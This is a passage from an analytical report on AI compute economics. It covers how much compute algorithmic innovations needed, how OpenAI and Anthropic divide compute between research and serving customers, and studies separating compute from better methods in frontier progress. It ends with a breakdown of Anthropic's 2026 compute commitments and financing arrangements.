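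For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. This included ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see how much it contributed. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the hardware, because a method such as ZeRO can need many chips but few operations.

| Innovation | Purpose | Operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
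|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of most language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO | Divides training data structures among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

These amounts are tiny by current standards. At the speed and price assumed above, all the experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper would take 33 chip-hours and cost about $67. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. For the other 27, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed across the catalogue grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. The computing that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year,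 so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a legal cap on compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. But if the trends continue, by 2028 the median innovation would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that need a significant number of operations would be about 10²⁴ operations. Caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

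The study counts only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method. As Barnett acknowledges, it omits failed attempts and much of the later work to check that a method still helps in large models. It also omits post-training and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully, so the totals may exceed what the inventions required. The study also gives each innovation the same weight, although the half that a cap would have blocked could have mattered more or less than the other half.

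The study is good evidence that a small group can invent a useful method with little compute. It is much weaker evidence about the needs of a frontier developer, which must pick the few methods worth using from hundreds of proposals and make sure they work together in a very expensive training run. A partner's chips probably help research most with those tasks.

### How developers divide their compute

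Denain and Wu cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data (training material that a model generates).

Two much smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate from the companies' Hong Kong listing documents that final training runs took 12% of Z.ai's research compute spending and 23% of MiniMax's. MiniMax's share may be higher because a company behind the frontier can learn what works from the leaders and skip some experiments, though Z.ai is also behind and its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51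 million.

These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and engineers stop to fix errors. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of the computation performed.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is the best recent source on how compute is divided between research and customers. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That puts the cost of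 serving customers below $3 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that $4.1 billion went to research and $2.7 billion to serving customers.

| Developer and period | Total compute cost | Research and development | Serving users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion | About $1.8 billion (the remainder) | Epoch AI; Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | Roughly half | Roughly half | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
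| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.945 billion | Most | Less than a third | EconoTimes; Downing |

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have moved in opposite directions. The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell from about three quarters to about half, perhaps because ChatGPT has so many free users. The share of Anthropic's compute used for serving its models fell from 40% to less than a third, although its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier.

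The change at Anthropic may be partly due to accounting. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, treating all direct costs of sales as compute. On those figures, Anthropic took in $1.67 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in 2025. The 2026 figures imply more than $5. Serving may have become much cheaper, but the two sources probably also count different costs as serving.

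Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute totals also differ in what they include. Anthropic pays for the computing when a customer uses Claude through a partner's cloud, so its total includes that cost. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the computing when its customers used OpenAI's models on Azure, so OpenAI's total excludes it. Epoch AI thinks this Microsoft capacity could have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

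Developers also use inference for their own research. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to attempt each problem many times. Producing synthetic data is also largely inference, and researchers use models to write code for their experiments. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If that continues for long, researchers will compete with customers for inference as well as for training capacity.

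### When customers and researchers need the same chips

Demand for compute has been growing faster than supply. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing three to four times a year and demand about ten times, though it cautioned that the two are hard to compare. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) noted in April that models were getting cheaper to use, but people responded by using them so much more that total spending kept rising. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, which still wasn't enough to meet demand.

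A developer without enough chips has to limit how much customers use its models, or have its researchers run fewer or smaller experiments or wait longer to run them. Customers bring in money immediately. Anthropic averages $5 or more of revenue per dollar of serving costs, though an extra chip brings in that much only if customers are waiting for it, as some are during a shortage. An experiment brings in nothing until it improves a model, and most never do. But a developer that keeps taking chips from its researchers will soon have a weaker model to sell. Anthropic kept spending most of its compute budget on research even while growth in consumer use was making Claude less reliable at peak hours.

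Developers can't freely shift all their computing capacity to research. When a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may not control those chips and so can't give them to researchers. Epoch AI estimates that this applied to roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Chips that the developer controls are easier to reassign, but a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, while low demand overnight frees some chips for only a few hours. Those hours are probably more useful for small experiments.

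SpaceX used Colossus 1 to train its Grok models before renting it to Anthropic. Epoch AI describes SpaceX's decision to rent out capacity as an overhaul of its business model. Anthropic raised its usage limits the day it announced the deal, which suggests that much of the new capacity went to serving customers, at least at first. Anthropic's researchers could also have benefited if the deal freed chips elsewhere for their work or meant that Anthropic didn't have to take chips from them.

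Developers can ease some of this rationing by renting more chips at short notice, but this is expensive. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, and about half of that was for short-term capacity. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts (quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the $5 billion of short-term compute and on $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. If the short-term capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit.

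## How much of frontier progress compute explains

Most new frontier models combine more training compute with better methods, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both co-authored by Neil Thompson, are among the most detailed attempts to separate the two contributions. One uses test scores of hundreds of released models, and the other uses experiments that compare old and new designs.

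### Test scores and training compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

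ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The release-period term δ captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term ν captures whatever a company does better than others at the same compute, its "secret sauce". The term ε captures everything specific to a single model.

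Mertens and colleagues estimated β at 0.79, so a model with ten times as much compute has log-odds that are 0.79 higher. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). A developer using the older methods would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to make up the difference. Meanwhile, the compute of the sample's top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold.

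Suppose a model scores 20%. It gets one answer right for every four wrong, so its log-odds are ln(0.25), or −1.39.

| Change | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 times the compute | 0.79 × log₁₀ 5,000 = 2.92 | 82% |
| 7.5-fold gain from shared methods | 0.79 × log₁₀ 7.5 = 0.69 | 33% |
| Both | 3.61 | 90% |

The better methods raise a model's score by 13 percentage points if it starts at 20% but by only 8 if it starts at 82%, so Mertens and colleagues add up the contributions in log-odds.

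The frontier comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. On these figures, compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared methods contributed +0.7 and the developers' own methods +0.3. The model-specific term contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute, judging by OpenAI's other models, and Llama 2 70B did better than expected, judging by Meta's.

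The study's estimate that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance refers to a model's total performance, not the improvement between two models. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5, but it depends on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a starting point of about 10¹⁸ operations, but give roughly 62% and 84% with one of 10²¹.

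Compute matters much less in the sample as a whole, where it explains 32% of the variation in scores. Developer effects explain another 14%, and nearly half is specific to individual models. Even among models from the same company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Method also matters more for small models. The smallest amount of compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold during the study, and shared methods and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the reduction. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites the study in noting that leading companies may keep some innovations to themselves, which would slow other developers' attempts to catch up.

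### Problems with the 80–90% figure

The biggest problem is the starting point. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample's first period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, that comes to roughly 13-fold, far less than 5,000-fold. With β at 0.79, a 13-fold increase adds about 0.87 to the log-odds, compared with 0.69 from shared methods. Compute would then account for about 56% of the combined gain.

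The compute figures for closed models are also uncertain. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish them, so Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models, including GPT-4.5. When they left those models out, the top model became DeepSeek V3, and the contribution from compute fell from +2.9 to +1.5 while shared methods stayed at +0.7. The parts in that version of the table don't add up to the stated total, so the split is approximate. Compute is still the largest contributor, but it contributes only about twice as much as shared methods.

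Large models also seem to gain less from extra compute than models do on average. For the 61 largest models from major developers, β was only 0.47, while the gain from shared methods was 0.80. With those values, a 5,000-fold increase in compute raises a model's score from 20% to about 58%, while better methods alone raise it from 20% to 36%. The implied efficiency gain from better methods is about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Sixty-one models are too few for a precise estimate, but they are the ones most like those at the frontier.

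A regression also can't show that compute caused the higher scores. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests. If good methods lead to big training runs, a regression attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from the methods. The bias runs the other way if developers with worse methods compensate with more compute. In a simulation with true algorithmic progress of 45% a year, Whitfill got estimates of 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether better methods went with more compute or less.

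Mertens and colleagues adjust for lasting differences between companies, which removes some of this bias. But they can't adjust for cases where a company finds a better method one year and then decides to scale it up. Partnerships may make the problem worse, because a cloud provider is probably more willing to pay for a huge training run when the developer's recent results look good.

The choice between the two tests that Mertens and colleagues tried matters less than one might expect. On difficult mathematics problems, they attributed 75% of frontier performance to compute at the start and 73% at the end. Shared methods gave an 11-fold gain on these problems, compared with 7.5-fold on the other test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best accuracy developers can reach with a given pretraining budget.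 On four of six tasks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, newer models kept exceeding the old limit, so better training is probably more important there.

### Whether better methods need more compute

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started with a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the individual innovations responsible.

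The first experiments were ablations that swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes helped only a little. A newer way of encoding word order cut compute by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the calculation that decides how strongly each unit responds) by 1.17. Moving the step that keeps internal values in a stable range cut it the most, by a factor of 1.87. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

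The gains from separate improvements also don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, which can look back at all the earlier tokens directly, with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. At the small scale they tested, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

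That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they trained both designs at a range of sizes. They fitted these curves, in which 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute would remove:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The scaling exponents, which set how fast loss falls as compute grows, matter most. With ten times the compute, the avoidable part of the loss falls by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a Transformer. An LSTM therefore needs a multiple of the Transformer's compute to reach the same loss, and that multiple grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute. A modern Transformer had nearly the same exponent as one with several components returned to older versions, so those refinements seem to help about equally at every size.

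The other method whose value depends on scale is a way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the 2022 formula was correct and calculated how much compute the 2020 advice would waste, but they didn't test the change by experiment.

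They then extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Together, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360)). The last row of changes includes a factor of 2, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain since 2012 might be only about 20-fold.

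Researchers still had to invent the Transformer, and the same chips would have produced much less progress without it, so the 88% isn't compute's share of the credit. The Transformer would also have contributed much less without the extra chips, which is why a developer with a wealthy partner can get more out of a published idea than a university group that reads the same paper.

### Objections and replies

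Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, and they ran the final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. They then extrapolated their curves by a factor of roughly 100,000 to reach 2023 compute budgets. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "heroically extrapolating" and suspects that the project was short of compute.

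Small errors in the exponents have large effects when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two designs' exponents by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 3,360. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

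The regression on 809 models is a weak test of whether newer methods help more at larger scale. If they did, β should have risen between periods. The estimates rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and then 0.80, but they are uncertain enough that the true increase could be zero. The sample also begins five years after the Transformer appeared, so it couldn't have captured the biggest change.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that Gundlach and colleagues may understate the role of scale. They treat mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2-fold gain, but other papers estimate gains of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and in both cases the gain keeps growing with compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT study, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to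 2025 along the historical path of compute, which is a doubling every 7 months, with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ operations, which is a doubling every 13 months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have found such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Past data can't rule this out, since the industry has never gone several years without more compute. If the suggestion is right, a developer that lost its partner's chips would progress more slowly, but the slowdown would be smaller than the Gundlach results imply.

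### How fast methods improve

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports published estimates of overall algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to calculate whether AI systems could speed up their own development without additional chips, and found that uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress mattered more to the answer than all the other inputs combined.

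Epoch AI lists estimates by Ho and colleagues from 2024 and 2025, by Aaron Scher, and by Parker Whitfill with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The table adds the two MIT studies and a 2026 experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The last column shows how much of the growth in effective compute would come from training compute if training compute grew fivefold a year.

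| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Stated range | Share from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | None per year | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 59% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 59% |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5-fold (7.5-fold over 19.5 months) | None per year | 56% |
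| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 47% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 41% |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 35% |

The lower estimates cover only pretraining, while Ho's best guess is meant to include reinforcement learning and other post-training. Whitfill's objection about selection also applies to many of the estimates. As a first rough correction, Whitfill suggested that the 2024 estimate might overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. Taken literally, that would turn a 3-fold annual gain into about 1.13-fold. Ho called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", though Whitfill stressed that the two figures behind his correction could differ for many other reasons.

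The most reasonable estimate seems to be that compute explains between about half and 70% of pretraining progress, because that range corresponds to efficiency gains of roughly 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This estimate treats compute and efficiency as separate factors, but some of the measured efficiency gains would have been smaller without larger training runs.

Better data may also explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Ho notes that a 10-fold annual gain in efficiency would make DeepSeek V3 about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs aren't that different. Filtered text, synthetic data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) could explain part of the difference. Distillation can also make the small model look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually don't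 count the compute that went into the larger model.

Patel and a co-author tested the role of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and data and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

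Those models were tiny by frontier standards, and careful filtering may help small models most. A large model can also learn from mediocre text, and heavy filtering leaves less text to train on. The experiment also captures little of the benefit of methods that mainly keep huge training runs stable. So it is good evidence that data matters, but weaker evidence that data matters three times as much as model design at the frontier.

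### Reasoning training

Most of these estimates are of little use for understanding reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of these models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on how much compute such models use while reasoning. When they included the ten, scale explained less of frontier progress but remained the largest factor.

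The omission matters because developers shifted their effort from pretraining to post-training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a million-fold increase in pretraining compute between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then only a further tenfold increase for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon retired. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. If so, growth in pretraining compute explains almost none of OpenAI's progress in that period.

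Compute overall could still explain much of this progress, because OpenAI was also using more of it for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, summarizing a 2025 analysis, ranks reasoning models as an improvement comparable to the Transformer, at least on some tests. The analysis estimated that the gain was equivalent to a roughly 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost more to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3.

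The best controlled evidence on how reasoning training depends on pretraining comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them with reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

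A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models trained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. When the total budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. The best share for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

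Reinforcement learning mostly raised the chance that a model's first answer was right. For the larger models, it did little to raise the chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 attempts, and additional pretraining often raised that chance more. A developer that scaled only reinforcement learning might therefore be limited by its pretrained model.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, where longer pretraining again led to higher scores and faster improvement. That model is still far from the frontier. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends strongly on scale, but knows of no study that measures how the gain changes with compute. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to work this out.

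## How financing secures compute years in advance

A developer that wants more compute in 2028 has to commit money well before then. Someone must find a site, secure electricity, put up a building and order the chips, and the companies that do this want to know who will pay them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Some of its contracts for power and data centres last 20 years.

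Suppliers ask for long commitments because they borrow to build. A gas-fired power plant beside a data centre may have only one customer, so banks lend more readily if that customer has agreed to pay for decades. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity, raise the price every year and pass on fuel costs without a cap. In return, Anthropic gets far more infrastructure than it could buy outright. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that would start later, between 2026 and 2028.

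Anthropic tries to commit to buildings early and chips later. This helps its researchers because a building leased today can house whichever chips best suit their methods when it opens.

Demand is hard to predict when ordering compute in advance. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of annual sales expects $40 billion next year and orders $20 billion of compute. If sales reach only $15 billion, it can't pay the bill from revenue. If it orders only $8 billion and there is enough demand for $40 billion in sales, it has to turn customers away, take chips from its researchers or rent more at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei described the same dilemma in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks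 possible. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past.

### Who loses if demand falls short

Developers and their suppliers can pay for compute in several ways, which differ mainly in who loses money if customers buy less AI than expected.

| Instrument | How it works | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | An investor buys part of the developer | The investor |
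| Cloud credit | A cloud provider invests computing time instead of cash | The provider, which could have sold that time |
| Payment regardless of use | The developer promises to spend a minimum amount | The developer while it can pay, then the supplier |
| Supplier financing | A supplier lends to its customer or buys its shares | The supplier |
| Share warrant | A supplier gives its customer the right to buy the supplier's shares at a set price | The supplier's shareholders, through lost sales and any shares already issued cheaply |
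| Lease | An owner of buildings or chips rents them out | The developer until the lease ends; the owner if the developer defaults or the equipment loses more value than expected |
| Debt | A developer, landlord or cloud company borrows | The borrower's shareholders first, then its lenders |
| Public offering | A company sells shares on a stock exchange | Public shareholders |

Large deals often combine several of these. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to arrange about $36 billion of debt. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets and debts, would use the money to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic would get the chips without having to raise the money to buy them itself. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, would protect the senior lenders if the chips were worth less than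 expected. If Anthropic stopped paying, the junior lenders would normally lose money first, and Broadcom might have to cover part of the senior lenders' losses.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments in October 2026 ranged from $542 billion to about $800 billion, mostly because journalists counted different contracts. Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of commitments with an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity due from 2028. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. The larger figure probably adds $125.2 billion of chip rent and the upper TPU estimate to the $475 billion, which gives almost exactly $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts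 the total at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic's first filing left the official total blank. It did give the main parts:

| Part of the October filing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases, as of June 30 | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed but not started, as of June 30 | $321.4 billion |
| New or amended agreements after June 30 | About $245 billion |
| Simple sum | About $832 billion |

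The simple sum is only a rough guide because the filing's categories overlap. In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its minimum commitment to Google had grown by $6.8 billion by then, which explains only a small part of the difference between the two totals. A second amendment on November 10 raised Anthropic's total to $900.9 billion.

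That is the best current figure, but it leaves out some likely spending. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this seems to be estimated spending on future TPU capacity.

The largest agreements differ a lot in how firmly they bind Anthropic. The table combines terms reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with Forlini's figure for chip rent.

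| Agreement | Amount | Dates | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon cloud | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity Microsoft doesn't deliver |
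| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Full delivery expected December 2026; ends in 2029 | 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Chip leases for Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion of rent, before interest | Five years | Not stated |
| Future TPU capacity | $125 billion to $150 billion, outside the official total | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, price and use |

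The three cloud minimums come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the November 2 total. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic needed only half of that computing, it would pay roughly $8 billion a year for computing it didn't use.

This protects Google only while Anthropic has money. If Anthropic ran out, Google would have unpaid bills, idle machines and shares in a failing company.

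SpaceX carries more of the risk in its agreements with Anthropic. They would cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either company can end them with 90 days' notice from early 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Elon Musk saying in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term. Because SpaceX can also withdraw the capacity, Anthropic can't safely plan a long training project around it unless it has chips elsewhere.

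About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total is conditional or can be terminated. For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on the facility. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional money by September 2027. That sum is too small to include the SpaceX payments that Anthropic could cancel in mid-2027, so the other $681.6 billion may also include some spending that Anthropic can avoid.

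Anthropic warns that suppliers who can't borrow may deliver capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all. If the capacity didn't arrive, Anthropic might save money, but its researchers would lack the chips. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

### Suppliers that lend to Anthropic

Google, Amazon and Broadcom also help Anthropic pay for compute. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access to that money depends partly on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets, and Google can delay the payments tied to them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue at $30 billion, which fits earlier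 press reports of $40 billion in total. Anthropic says its revenue has historically exceeded the targets. But if demand fell sharply, Google could hold back its money when Anthropic needed it.

Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares under an April agreement and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Anthropic therefore receives new money at about the time its bills grow.

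Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. They were supposed to become shares, but converting them would have taken Amazon above a 12% limit on its ownership. Amazon can recover these loans by reducing what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements, so it may be repaid even if Anthropic has no cash to spare.

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of quarterly rent on chips. Anthropic can't draw this money as cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic used them to put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion:

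$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

Researchers could use the chips straight away, but repaying the notes would leave less money for later projects. Broadcom bears the loss if Anthropic never repays.

### Whether Anthropic's revenue covers the bill

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute cost about twice as much as its revenue. Revenue then grew faster than the cost of the capacity the company had reserved, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue ($5.6 billion against $11.6 billion). In the next quarter it spent about 58 cents, because its compute bill grew by 77% while revenue grew by 47%.

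Fixed commitments work well for a developer while sales grow quickly, since each new customer helps pay for machines the developer has to pay for anyway, but they are dangerous if growth stops. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June.

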